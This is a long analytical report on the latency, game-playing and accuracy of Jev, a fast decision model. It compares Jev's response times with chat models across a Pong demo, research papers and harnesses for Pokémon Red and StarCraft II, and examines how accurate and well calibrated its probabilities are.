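Even if Jev made 47 correct decisions out of 47 over the 12 seconds, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. It could be even higher, because the 6% figure assumes that the decisions are independent. In Pong they aren't, because the position barely changes from one step to the next, so a model that gets one decision right will probably get the next one right too.

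Accuracy per move is a poor guide to the score. Suppose the ball is 20 steps away and the paddle has to move 10 steps to meet it. Each wrong move wastes two steps, one to go the wrong way and one to come back, so the paddle could make five wrong moves and still arrive in time. A model with 95% accuracy might never miss a ball, or it might make its few mistakes at the last moment and miss several. The number of balls returned would distinguish these cases.

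### The models that didn't play

GPT-5.6 Sol was a strange choice for a speed test. It is the most expensive of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 versions. The newsletter Latent Space lists it at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $1 and $6 for Luna, the cheapest version. A developer who wanted quick, simple moves would probably have started with Luna. Luna might still have been much slower than Jev, since a Vercel engineer said that replacing Luna with Jev made one of Vercel's safety checks 5 to 18 times faster.

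Claude Haiku 4.5 was a more natural opponent because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, fast models. But this version was nearing replacement. Willison (2026) noted on 28 September, 11 days after the test, that Anthropic had promised Haiku 5.5 "in the coming weeks".

A more serious omission is that the test included no small model running locally. Cheng and colleagues' this-that-model-1.0 takes 30.9 milliseconds to make a decision on a laptop, about a seventh of Jev's average in the Pong test. In the games run by Pan and colleagues, two open decision models with about 4 billion parameters each, JevK5 and StartLux 4B, averaged 0.25 and 0.28 seconds per response, while Jev averaged 0.52. These timings come from different hardware and questions, so they don't establish which model is fastest, but they make it quite possible that Jev would not have won a Pong test that included such models.

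An even smaller model can play Pong. Hugging Face's *Mr. Pong* describes a neural network trained to play table tennis on a computer. It takes 16 numbers as input and chooses between the same three moves: stay, up and down. Judging by the layer sizes on the page, it has a few tens of thousands of parameters, against 1.88 billion for this-that-model-1.0. Such a network can do nothing else, whereas Jev can take on a new task as soon as a developer describes it in words. Comparing Jev with general chat models therefore makes sense, but only if Pong stands in for tasks that need a general model.

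The most informative player to add would have been an open LLM, with the program either limiting it to one output token or reading its label probabilities directly. If it had answered in about 200 milliseconds, the test would have shown that a developer can get Jev's speed from an ordinary model by asking for less text.

### Ably's interest, and the case for the demo

Ably doesn't compete with any of the companies whose models it tested. Ably's *AI Transport* describes its product for AI agents, which keeps a session going when a user loses the connection or switches devices. The product works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as local ones. O'Riordan had no obvious commercial reason to prefer Jev to the others.

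O'Riordan did have a reason to want AI to look fast enough for live software. A network delay of 50 milliseconds lengthens the wait for a 2.5-second answer by 2%, which hardly anyone will notice, but it lengthens the wait for a 227-millisecond answer by 22%. The faster the models become, the more it is worth paying a company like Ably to speed up the rest of the system. O'Riordan had been arguing for better infrastructure for months before Jev appeared. Ably's *Latest posts by Matthew O'Riordan* lists a post from December 2025 on the "transport layer" that AI products need, and four more from March and April 2026 on sessions and infrastructure for agents.

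This interest probably explains why O'Riordan chose a live game, where a delay is easy to see. It doesn't make the numbers wrong, and he was open about how he got them. He offered the test as a demonstration of latency and published the code, so anyone with access to the models can rerun it, replace Sol with Luna or add a local model.

If the test is seen as a demonstration of speed, several of its apparent faults are reasonable design choices. Supplying the arrival point made the task easy enough for the chat models to do almost perfectly, so their latency wasn't caused by the difficulty of the problem. Pausing the ball let every model finish its answer. A one-line rule beats all four models at Pong, but that doesn't undermine the demonstration, because the game is only a way to display response times.

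Running the test only once is harder to defend. Services slow down when they are busy, and the test took place during the rush after Jev's launch, five days before TypeSafe had to pause new sign-ups. A single run isn't enough to distinguish a service's normal latency from a temporary slowdown. Such a slowdown could have affected Jev's result as easily as those of the other three models.

Even so, temporary delays would have to account for 91% of Haiku's average latency for it to have matched Jev. Kunal's 597 milliseconds for the first token alone is still 2.6 times Jev's mean for a complete answer. So it is fairly safe to conclude that Jev was faster than these three chat models at this task. The figure of 11 to 15 times is much less certain, and repeating the test on another day or through another gateway could easily give 5 or 20.

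### What a better-controlled test would add

The most useful change would be to test the models on the same game twice, once with the game paused during each response and once with it running. Pan and colleagues did this in RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game. They kept 60 of the tasks for final testing. They ran Jev and the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol on the same tasks with the game paused during each response, at normal speed, and at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed. The starting conditions, instructions and permitted actions stayed the same.

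GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response. With the games paused, it outscored Jev in five of the six types. With the games running at normal speed, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. This change in timing alone was enough to reverse the ranking, and the Pong test used only the paused format, which favours slow models. A live version would probably have given Jev a more impressive and fairer win, because the score would have reflected response time.

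Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, a separate benchmark with a confusingly similar name, offer a way to separate a model from the servers it runs on. Besides a live clock and a paused one, they use a "Token Clock", which advances the game according to how much the model writes. If a model generates *n* tokens before it acts, the delay in game time is

Δ*t* = *n* / *κ*

where *κ* is the number of tokens allowed per second of game time. The researchers set it at 64. A 20-token answer then costs 0.3 seconds and a 200-token answer 3.1 seconds, however busy the service is. In the Pong test, this would have shown whether the chat models were slow because they wrote too much or because their services were slow. It can't easily include Jev, though. Tang and colleagues left the decision models out of this part of their study because those models don't report output tokens.

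They also ran every task three times and counted how often a model succeeded in all three attempts. With a live clock, Jev answered in less than a second but did this on only 8% of the 50 tasks. The slower GPT-6 Astra did it on 36%, the best result of the 12 models. The models received a new observation only once a second, so answering in 0.2 seconds rather than 0.9 probably brought little advantage. More than half of the tasks also took place on simulated websites, where understanding the instructions may matter more than reacting quickly. Whether speed or judgement decides a live test depends heavily on how fast its world changes, so a new Pong test should use several ball speeds.

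It should also include the one-line rule, to show the best possible score, and a small local model. One open LLM should play twice, once writing its moves and once with the program reading its probabilities directly, to measure the saving from not writing text. Withholding the ball's arrival point in some games would test whether the models can work out its path themselves. That would be hard for Jev, given TypeSafe's warning about arithmetic.

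Finally, the test needs more decisions, collected at different times of day. With 47 decisions, Jev's p95 depends on the two or three slowest, so one brief network delay could change it considerably. With 400, it would depend on about 20. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the slowest of the four, could make 400 decisions in less than half an hour.

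## How large is the speed advantage in other measurements?

In most independent tests, Jev's median latency was between 150 and 450 milliseconds, within the 70 to 500 milliseconds that TypeSafe advertises. Published comparisons with chat models vary much more, from about as fast to about 220 times as fast, mainly because the testers had the chat models write very different amounts of text.

### TypeSafe's own figures

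In the launch post, Almeida claimed that Jev is 40 to 200 times faster than LLMs of similar intelligence on the kind of question it is built for. TypeSafe's headline figure is 193.6 times. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* rounds this to 193 in the headline and 194 in the text, presents it as a maximum, and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models Jev was compared with.

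The ratios don't follow from the two ranges in the launch post. Almeida linked to an outside benchmark site for the claim that LLMs take 3 to 329 seconds. Dividing that range by the other, 70 to 500 milliseconds, gives anything from 6 to 4,700. TypeSafe probably took its ratios from its own evaluations, which cover security incidents, records of AI agents' work, invoices and customer service, according to *Emo-Jev* (2026), a study of emotion classification. In these evaluations, TypeSafe compares each model with the average answer of two frontier models, not with a human answer key. Its software also prompts the chat models to write out their probabilities, which makes their output longer.

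If Jev took between 70 and 500 milliseconds, a ratio of 193.6 means the other model took between 14 and 97 seconds. At the 12 milliseconds per token measured in *JevSpawn*, a model can produce about 1,100 tokens in 14 seconds, close to the 1,212 that GPT-5 averaged per question in the test by Cheng and colleagues. The other model therefore almost certainly reasoned at length before it answered. In the Pong test, O'Riordan turned reasoning off, and the ratio was only 11 to 15.

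TypeSafe also benefited from running the evaluations on laptops near its own servers. From the East Coast, each request would have taken perhaps 70 milliseconds longer. That delay is negligible for a model that needs 14 seconds, but it would double the latency of Jev's fastest answers and cut a speed ratio from 193.6 to about 97.

### What independent researchers measured

*Typed Decision Models*, by Lijuan Tang and Yuemeng Zheng of Northeastern University, reviews 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September 2026, 22 of which tested Jev itself. The review is a useful guide to the early measurements, but it covers only the first nine days after the launch, and seven of the papers that evaluated a model gave no latency.

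**Judging answers.** *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports one of the more careful timing tests. Jev and 16 other models made judgements such as which of two replies was better or whether the evidence supported an answer. The chat models had to return a verdict and a probability for each label, with no explanation, and the reasoning models mostly ran at low effort. The researchers took their timings from a separate set of 120 judgements, because their cost-logging software had slowed down the main runs.

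Jev's median time per judgement was 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.89 for GPT-6 Astra. This made Jev about 13 times faster than Astra, the model that Tom's Hardware mentioned alongside the figure of 193.6. Astra would have had to take 29 seconds per judgement to be 193.6 times slower than Jev. The gap was a little wider at the 95th percentile, where Jev took 0.24 seconds and Astra took 3.86.

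Tang and Zheng report that Jev had a smaller lead in a study by Deng and colleagues. The study asked models to make 20 choices that feed into scientific calculations and repeated each one five times. Jev took 0.34 seconds and GPT-5.6 Sol took 1.39 seconds, 4.1 times as long.

**Network requests.** Some of the smallest gaps appear in *Replacing Large Language Models with Jev Decision Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Technology Sydney. It tested models on interpreting requests to a network of small local servers. A user might ask the network to urgently read the text in an image without sending the image off-site. The model fills in four to eight fields, such as the service wanted, where it may run and how urgent the request is.

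The first version of the paper, which Tang and Zheng reviewed, reported that Jev's median latency was 16% to 27% lower than that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, making Jev up to 1.4 times as fast. An expanded version, with 33 test conditions, reported that it was 22.7% to 64.5% lower than that of the fastest chat model, making Jev up to 2.8 times as fast.

On short requests, the median response times were 0.27 seconds for Jev, 0.38 for DeepSeek, 0.65 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 1.77 for Qwen3.8-Flash. The three chat models each wrote a short structured output, with reasoning turned off for DeepSeek and Qwen and at its lowest setting for GLM. Jev's lead grew when the researchers put eight requests into one message, because the chat models had eight times as many answers to write. DeepSeek's median rose to 0.82 seconds, while Jev's rose to 0.29.

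**Rubric judging.** At the other extreme, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that chat models took 30 to 220 times as long as Jev to grade answers against lists of criteria. Jev finished the whole batch in 29 seconds, while Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek took 859, 950 and 6,298 seconds.

A batch's total time depends on how fast a service answers each request and how many it handles at once. Jev handled 8 requests at a time and took 0.18 to 0.20 seconds for each, so the batch must have contained roughly 1,200 requests. Luna handled at least 16 at a time on many of the tasks. If it received the same number of requests, each took 11 seconds or more. In the test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, however, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled a contract in about a second. Reasoning, retries or limits on the number of requests probably account for most of the difference.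 The researchers blame a rate limit for most of the time taken by Decider, another decision model in the study. Their ratios are useful for someone processing a large batch, but they don't show how long a single user would wait.

**Vercel's safety check.** The cloud company Vercel used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether commands were safe to run. One of its engineers told the news site TechCrunch that answers came 5 to 18 times faster after it switched to Jev. Tech Trenches, which relays the claim, points out that Vercel published no test set. The range could reflect differences in command length or in how busy the service was. Vercel had also added Jev to its own developer tools by 19 September, which gave it some interest in a good result. Still, a company that replaces a model in its own product has good reason to measure the change properly, and the speedup is plausible if the chat model it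 replaced reasoned briefly or explained its verdicts.

### The ratios side by side

| Task | Rival | Jev's time | Rival's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric judging, whole batch | Luna, Gemini, DeepSeek | 29 s | 859–6,298 s | 30–220 |
| TypeSafe's evaluations | Leading LLMs | 0.07–0.5 s | not stated | up to 193.6 |
| Games, Pan and colleagues | GPT-6.1-sol, reasoning | 0.52 s | about 19 s | about 37 |
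| Vercel's safety check | GPT-5.6 Luna | not stated | not stated | 5–18 |
| Pong | Three chat models, reasoning off | 0.23 s | 2.5–3.5 s | 11–15 |
| Judging answers | GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 0.15 s | 1.89 s | 13 |
| Network requests, short | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.27 s | 1.77 s | 6.5 |
| Scientific choices | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 s | 1.39 s | 4.1 |
| Judging answers | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.15 s | 0.55 s | 3.7 |
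| Network requests, eight per message | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.29 s | 0.82 s | 2.8 |
| Network requests, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.27 s | 0.38 s | 1.4 |
| One label for a contract | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.15 s | 1.10 s | 1.0 |

Reasoning probably explains more of this spread than anything else. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a study of open decision models, shows its effect on one model running on one chip. Jeff-1.1-Large, which has 31 billion parameters, took about 0.06 seconds per decision without reasoning and 0.74 with it. With reasoning, it wrote only 35 tokens per decision on average, yet was 12 times slower. That difference is as large as the gap in Pong, even though the hardware, network and model size were the same.

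The speed advantage also depends on how fast the rival's servers are. When Li, Wang and colleagues went from four fields to eight, DeepSeek's answers grew by 28 tokens but took about 60 milliseconds longer, or roughly 2 milliseconds per token. The small open model Qwen3.5-4B, which they ran on their own hardware, needed about 23 milliseconds for each extra token. Compared with a service as fast as DeepSeek's, a model that avoids writing 25 tokens saves very little time.

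Jev's lead over DeepSeek grew only slightly with longer inputs. As requests lengthened from about 40 tokens to 16,384, Jev's median time rose from 0.27 to 0.42 seconds and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.64, so the ratio went from 1.4 to 1.5. The research organisation Epoch AI measured how long other rivals, GPT-5.6 and Claude models, took to produce their first token with reasoning off. Claude's delay grew almost in proportion to the length of the input, while GPT-5.6's grew faster. Jev's lead on very long documents may therefore depend on which company's model it is compared with.

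### Why did GPT-5.6 Sol take 1.39 seconds in one test and 3.5 in another?

Sol took 2.5 times as long in Pong as in the scientific test, although reading a few numbers and choosing a move seems like the easier task. Jev was about 1.5 times faster in Pong, taking 0.23 seconds compared with 0.34 in the scientific test. Together, these two changes (2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.8) explain why Jev's speed advantage over Sol was 3.8 times as large in Pong, at 15.4 to 1, as in the scientific test, at 4.1 to 1.

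Reasoning is an unlikely cause, because O'Riordan had turned it off, which should have made Sol faster in Pong if anything. The region can't explain much either. Even a request that crosses the Pacific and back spends only about 0.15 seconds in transit, and the difference is 2.1 seconds.

That kind of delay does matter for Jev. In the Sydney test, none of Jev's 300 answers to plainly worded requests arrived within 0.2 seconds, while more than half did in the Carnegie Mellon test. Distance would explain this if Li, Wang and colleagues sent their requests from Australia. The requests also went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many models. A fixed delay lowers the speed ratio because it adds the same amount to both models' times. Without 0.15 seconds of shared delay, Jev would have been 1.8 times as fast as DeepSeek on short requests, instead of 1.4 times.

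The load on a provider can change a model's latency much more. Li, Wang and colleagues varied the number of services that a request could choose from. Qwen3.8-Flash had a median latency of 2.86 seconds with 64 services and 1.40 seconds with 128. A longer list can't make a model faster, so the provider was probably busier during the first run. Jev took 0.29 and 0.31 seconds in the same two conditions. A similar slowdown at OpenAI could account for much of Sol's extra time in Pong.

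The output format is the other likely cause, if it let Sol write more in Pong than in the scientific test. A slow gateway could also have contributed.

According to Latent Space, customers can pay twice as much for a fast version of GPT-6 Astra that runs up to 2.5 times faster. If the full speedup applied to the entire wait, Jev would be about 5 times faster than Astra in the judging test, down from 13.

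### When the answer is already stored

Li, Wang and colleagues added a cache that stored each finished decision and reused it, without calling a model, whenever exactly the same text came in again. (If software stores only a model's work on a shared document, the model still has to answer each request.) When they sent requests that repeated eight descriptions, the cache answered 89% to 97% of them. The median time to complete a request, including the work itself, fell to between 0.06 and 0.09 seconds with Jev and with all three chat models. In the first version of the paper, the median gap between Jev and DeepSeek fell below a millisecond.

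The gap disappears because the cache answers the median request without calling a model. New requests still take as long as before, so Jev keeps its advantage on text that rarely repeats, such as emails or support tickets, but loses most of that advantage when the same few commands recur. Few researchers check which case applies to them. Of the 20 papers that Tang and Zheng could judge on this point, only three gave latencies both with and without a cache.

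### From faster decisions to faster programs

A program also spends time on things other than decisions. If decisions take up a share *f* of its running time and a new model makes them *s* times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

With *f* = 0.4 and *s* = 13, the result is 1.6. Even an instant model could only raise it to 1.7.

The measurements Tang and Zheng collected from complete systems are in this range. A memory system for AI agents took 0.93 seconds with Jev and 1.47 seconds with the comparison system. An agent that operates a phone needed 133 seconds per completed task instead of 197, mainly because it called its large model less often. A program that looks for security holes took 26.9 minutes instead of 32.2, but its developer ran each version only once.

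Sending hard cases to a stronger model reduces the time saved. Li, Miao and colleagues had Jev judge each case first and sent the uncertain ones to GPT-6 Astra, an arrangement called escalation. The median wait was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for Astra alone. But in their main test, 31% of the cases went to Astra and had to wait for both models, so the average wait must have been well above the median.

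Mistakes can also add time. *General Decision Models* reports a test of Jev on τ-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer over many steps. When Jev chose the next action, the typical conversation took less time, but the slowest ones took longer than before.

Under heavy load, however, a small difference in latency can have a very large effect. In the Sydney test, the system could interpret four requests at once. Jev took 0.27 seconds per request, so it could handle about 15 a second. When 16 arrived every second, Jev completed more than 90% correctly and within the two-second deadline. DeepSeek completed only 9%, because requests arrived faster than it could answer them and most missed the deadline. At four requests a second, DeepSeek had kept up easily and completed slightly more than Jev.

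### Newer decision models

By October, Jev had competitors that also answered without writing out text. *General Decision Models* introduced two of them, SII-Decision-4B and SII-Decision-27B, which answer a typical question in about 60 and 110 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Jeff-1.1-Large's time of 60 milliseconds is in the same range. All three times are shorter than Jev's median in any of the tests above, but the researchers ran these models on their own hardware, with no internet delay and no other customers to serve.

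Which model is faster can depend on the length of the input. Li, Wang and colleagues ran SemIf-Qwen3.5-4B, an open decision model, on an H100. It took 0.12 seconds on short requests, compared with 0.27 for Jev. Jev was faster on long inputs: it took 0.34 seconds at 8,192 tokens, compared with 0.60 for SemIf, and 0.42 seconds at 16,384 tokens, compared with 1.16. This may just be because TypeSafe uses more or faster chips for each request. A company that wants to replace Jev with a local model therefore has to time the local model on texts as long as its own.

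The fairest comparison for Jev is now with another hosted decision model. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft released one, Microsoft-Decision-1, in October. It is available through OpenRouter, the gateway that Li, Wang and colleagues used for Jev. A developer can send both models the same questions through the same gateway, which removes several of the differences that make the ratios in the table hard to compare.

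## Can fast single decisions add up to playing a game well?

Pong paused while Jev produced each answer, and it required no planning. Longer games do, and Jev has done well at them only when something else supplied the plan. By late September 2026, Jev had finished Pokémon Red and helped to beat the strongest non-cheating computer opponent in StarCraft II. In both cases, part of the work was done by a large chat model and by the harness, the ordinary code that prepares a model's input, lists its options and carries out its answer.

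### Chat models at the controls

Two years earlier, chat models were poor at controlling games directly. *Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on seven Atari games, using images of the screen. The models wrote a short reason before each move, which took three of them 2 to 3 seconds and took GPT-4 Turbo 5 to 7 seconds. Their scores averaged between 8.5% and 23.2% of a human player's. Pong was their worst game: all four scored between −22.5 and −26, while random moves scored −20 and a human scored 2.

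The researchers blame the models' slowness and weak spatial reasoning. The models could usually name the objects on the screen but were much worse at judging their relative positions. Slowness would have ruled out live play, but it can't have lowered the scores here, because the emulator advanced only when it received a move. Each move also lasted eight frames instead of the usual four, which may have made the paddle harder to place.

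O'Riordan's Pong test avoided the spatial problem by giving the models the ball's arrival point as a number. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from both better models and harnesses that give this kind of help. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote a paragraph before every button press in Pokémon Red and hadn't finished the game after more than a month, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Gitpedia's *Continual harness* reports that Google's Gemini has since finished three Pokémon games with a purpose-built harness. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running three chat models on Pokémon Red, found that the result depended heavily on the harness.

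### Pokémon Red

Andrew Boyd's company, Standard Agents, sells a platform for building AI agents. On 17 September, the day of the Pong test, he announced his attempt to have Jev play Pokémon Red. The date comes from TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5*. Jev beat the game's final opponent on 23 September.

Jev never saw the screen. During play, the harness gave it a list of options with relevant facts, and Jev picked one. Claude Opus 5 read the game log, looked for places where Jev was stuck, and changed the options or their wording. Viewers sent tips through a chat, and the useful ones also went into the options.

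The harness's changelog had 474 entries, most of which paired a failure with the change made in response. Over six days, that is about one change every 18 minutes, day and night. Tom's Hardware lists some of the failures:

- Jev walked into a closed entrance 53 times.
- It crossed the same ladder in a cave 124 times in ten minutes.
- It beat all four of the game's elite trainers, lost to the Champion's Alakazam, and had to beat the four again before it won.

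Speed helped little with any of this. Pokémon Red waits for the player's input, and a fast model stuck in a loop just repeats the loop more often. When Jev got stuck, the harness eventually requested a decision every six seconds instead of about every second, which saved money.

Tom's Hardware contrasts the run with Anthropic's Pokémon stream, where Claude Opus 4.5 still hadn't finished the game in January 2026. The comparison is weak evidence of which model plays better, because Boyd's harness kept improving in response to Jev's mistakes. A chat model given the same lists of options might also have finished.

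Christian Mathiesen of the software company Frigade tried Jev with much less help. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. His later harness read the game's memory and listed the legal options for Jev to choose from. *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, the project page, credits a guide with telling Jev where to go next. Frigade sells on-screen guides for software, so the remark is also an advertisement, but it fits the first version's failure to leave Pallet Town.

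Other hobby projects divide the work in similar ways. *Jev in the Wild* (2026), a survey of software built on Jev, describes a Super Mario controller in which code extracts the player's movement, nearby enemies and timing from the emulator. Jev then picks one of a few prepared button sequences. In jevot's *Jev plays The Oregon Trail*, Jev makes every choice in the 1990 game, while an LLM advises it and keeps notes on strategy.

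### Doom and air combat

Speed matters more in games that don't wait. TypeSafe's launch post included the shooting game Doom among the team's favourite examples. Jev answered ten queries a second, at a cost of about $7 an hour. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so the size of each query follows:

- $7 buys about 167 million tokens.
- Ten queries a second is 36,000 an hour.
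- 167 million ÷ 36,000 is about 4,600 tokens per query.

That is several pages of text ten times a second. The harness has to describe the situation again in every request, and Jev only chooses among the actions the harness lists.

An air-combat game had similar requirements. In *AIが人間のようにゲームをプレイ 話題の「Jev」を試してわかったこと*, the columnist 新 (2026) used Jev to fly both his own plane, deciding every 0.2 seconds, and an enemy ace, deciding every 0.8 seconds. A battle of about two minutes used roughly 3 million tokens and cost $0.126. If each decision was one request, the battle took about 750 requests, averaging about 4,000 tokens each.

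Jev can make ten decisions a second and still take longer than a tenth of a second to react. If an answer takes 0.3 seconds, the harness has sent three newer queries by the time it arrives. Answering quickly also doesn't guarantee good play. In the live games run by Pan and colleagues, Jev beat a slow reasoning model but still averaged less than 14 points out of 100.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II tests both fast reactions and long-term planning. Players mine minerals, build bases and armies, and fight, all in real time. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the planning to GPT-6 Astra, which set goals, spending priorities and the conditions for attacking. Jev chose the next command, such as building a unit or retreating, and code placed the buildings and carried out the orders.

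| | Jev alone | Jev with GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Games and opponents | 1, at level 2 | 4, at levels 5, 6, 7 and 7 |
| Result | No win in 20 minutes | 4 wins, in 11 to 16 minutes |
| Most bases held | 1 | 4 to 6 |
| Attacks reversed within two seconds | 5 | 0 |
| Jev's median latency | 0.41 s | 0.42 s |
| Model cost per game | $0.11 | $3.71 |

Level 7 is the strongest built-in opponent without an unfair advantage. The combined system lost a separate game at level 8, where the opponent can see more of the map.

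When Jev played alone, it never built a second base, partly because the harness listed only what Jev could afford. A base costs 400 minerals. Jev often chose to wait, but it always bought something cheaper before it had saved enough. Its balance never went above 335 in 1,024 requests, so a second base never appeared among its options.

In one of the level 7 wins, GPT-6 called for a second base a minute and a half into the game, which allowed the harness to hold back less important spending. When the balance reached 400, the option to build it appeared on Jev's list. Little was left to decide by then, and Jev chose the option in 0.39 seconds.

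The comparison wasn't controlled, so it doesn't establish that the planner turned a losing player into a winning one. Jev played only one game alone, against a different, weaker opponent. The difference in opponents makes the planner look better, but the researchers had also improved the descriptions of the options and the code that carried them out. The harness also enforced parts of the plan, and a fixed rule to save for a second base might have helped the economy as much as GPT-6 did. To isolate the planner's effect, the researchers propose next running the same harness from the same starting conditions with the planner on and off.

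The planner helped much less in small battles, where Jev gave orders to individual units. The combined system won 7 of 105 battles, compared with 3 for Jev alone, although the average share of enemy units it destroyed rose from 16.5% to 37.7%. One common mistake was to keep attacking with a weapon that was still reloading. Jev moved the unit away in only 63 of the 930 decisions where a unit in this position was under attack at close range and could have retreated. The battles paused until every unit had its orders, so slow decisions didn't cause these failures.

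### Why good choices don't add up

Suppose a game needs 50 correct decisions in a row and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the decisions are independent, its chance of finishing is *p*⁵⁰, which is about 8% at 95% accuracy and 61% at 99%. *Typed Decision Models* therefore warns that accuracy per step is a poor guide to success when a decision model controls a whole task.

Real games differ from this formula in two ways. First, many mistakes can be undone, so the formula is too pessimistic. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) replayed the wrong choices of 14 fast systems, including Jev. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as text games, 86% to 90% of the mistakes added at most one step. Second, mistakes can repeat. If an action changes nothing, the next request looks much like the last one, so a model that chose wrongly is likely to do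 so again.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* measured this in five games where Jev chose every action:

| Game | What the player does | Jev's success | Reference player |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 35% | 90% |
| TextWorld | Finding objects and cooking | 42% | 100% |
| BabyAI-Text | Moving and carrying on a grid | 21% | 100% |
| FrozenLake | Crossing slippery ice with holes | 13% | 75% |
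| Blackjack | Asking for another card or stopping | 43% | 44% |

Jev did best at blackjack, where a hand takes only one or two decisions and the cards that matter are visible. It made the optimal choice 90% of the time. In BabyAI-Text, it matched the expert on 52% of first steps but only 7% of steps from the seventh onward, worse than random choice. It kept walking into walls and objects. In ALFWorld, 45% of its steps repeated one of the previous two, even though every request included the full history. The open model Qwen3.8-27B did better in ALFWorld, completing 54.5% of the tasks, but got stuck in the same way in BabyAI-Text.

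Many of these failures seem to come from asking Jev to predict and choose in a single pass. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, tested this with small games in which two players choose at the same time. In one of them, the opponent had three moves, X, Y and Z, and these were the payoffs for two of Jev's options:

| Jev's option | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
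|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54 | 2 | 83 | 46.3 |
| C | 86 | 85 | 62 | 77.7 |

The opponent's payoffs made Z its best move whatever Jev did, so the right answer for Jev was B. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79, as if the opponent were choosing at random. When the request stated that the opponent would play Z, Jev gave B a probability of 0.96.

Across 90 games with this kind of trap, Jev's accuracy was 33% on its own and 98% when it was told the opponent's move. Jev could usually predict that move when asked in a separate request, and including the prediction in a second request raised its accuracy to 94%.

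### Giving Jev the missing step

The same approach works in longer games. In the ALFWorld tests by Yang and colleagues, Jev alone completed 31% of the tasks. It completed 59% when code tried every command in a copy of the game and showed Jev the immediate results. When the code also listed the commands that each command would make possible, Jev completed 87%. A simple word-matching rule with the same information completed only 13%, so Jev's judgement contributed a lot.

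Tests with a simulated robot gave a similar result. Jev solved none of 20 stacking tasks when it had to set the force of each motor. It solved 9 when it could choose skills such as "lift" or "place", which code then carried out. A hand-written controller using the same skills solved 8. With new instructions, Jev solved 22 of 40 tasks and the hand-written controller solved 3. Jev was useful here because it could apply existing skills to a task described in words.

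A plan can help even without a simulation. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave Jev 644 situations from ALFWorld and changed only the information in the request. Adding relevant facts, such as what the player was holding, raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points. Stating the next sub-goal, such as going to the sink before putting a dirty knife away, raised it by 16 points, from about 72% to 88%. Unlike the StarCraft study, this was a controlled test of planning, but it measured single decisions rather than whole games.

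Jev identified the next sub-goal correctly only two-thirds of the time, so a stronger model or a programmer may have to supply it, adding delay and cost. In the StarCraft wins, GPT-6 took a median of 27.6 seconds to produce a plan and accounted for 96% of the model cost. The delay was acceptable because the plan stayed useful for many of Jev's decisions. In a game where the strategy has to change every few seconds, Jev would be following an outdated plan.

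Code can't always supply the missing step either. The ALFWorld method needs an exact copy of the game, and trying every command takes much more computation when the consequences appear only several moves later. Jev also sometimes chooses badly even when nothing is hidden. In a poker test, *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (backnotprop, 2026) gave Jev a straight and showed it the opponent's cards, which made a flush. A flush beats a straight, but all five times Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had.

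## How often are the fast answers right, and do the probabilities mean what they say?

Jev's accuracy on simple judgements about short English texts is often above 90%. On several harder tests, Jev has trailed the best chat models by about 6 to 20 percentage points. Its probabilities usually separate likely cases from unlikely ones, but they don't reliably match how often it is right. When Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, it was right 98% of the time on one test and 65% on another.

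### A valid answer can still be wrong

Jev's answers can be wrong even when they have the correct form. The "Zero Hallucinations" claim on TypeSafe AI's home page and Almeida's claim at the launch that Jev "can't hallucinate" are true only of the form. In the poker test, Jev chose a listed option every time but still bet everything on a losing hand. Tom's Hardware adds that a hostile input can mislead Jev, and that Jev can answer the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning.

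Developers who give Jev long lists of options should also check that its replies are valid. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models work out what people know, believe and feel. One experiment paired every possible answer with every possible reason, so a question with four answers had 16 options. About 7.5% of Jev's replies failed the paper's validity checks, compared with less than 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The checks required the probabilities to add up to 1 and the selected option to have the highest probability. Requests that failed outright were also counted, so the failures don't show that Jev chose an option that wasn't on the list.

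### Agreement with two chat models

TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks, according to *Typed Decision Models*. Its case for Jev's accuracy therefore rests on the evaluations mentioned earlier, which score each model by how closely it matches the average answer of two frontier models.

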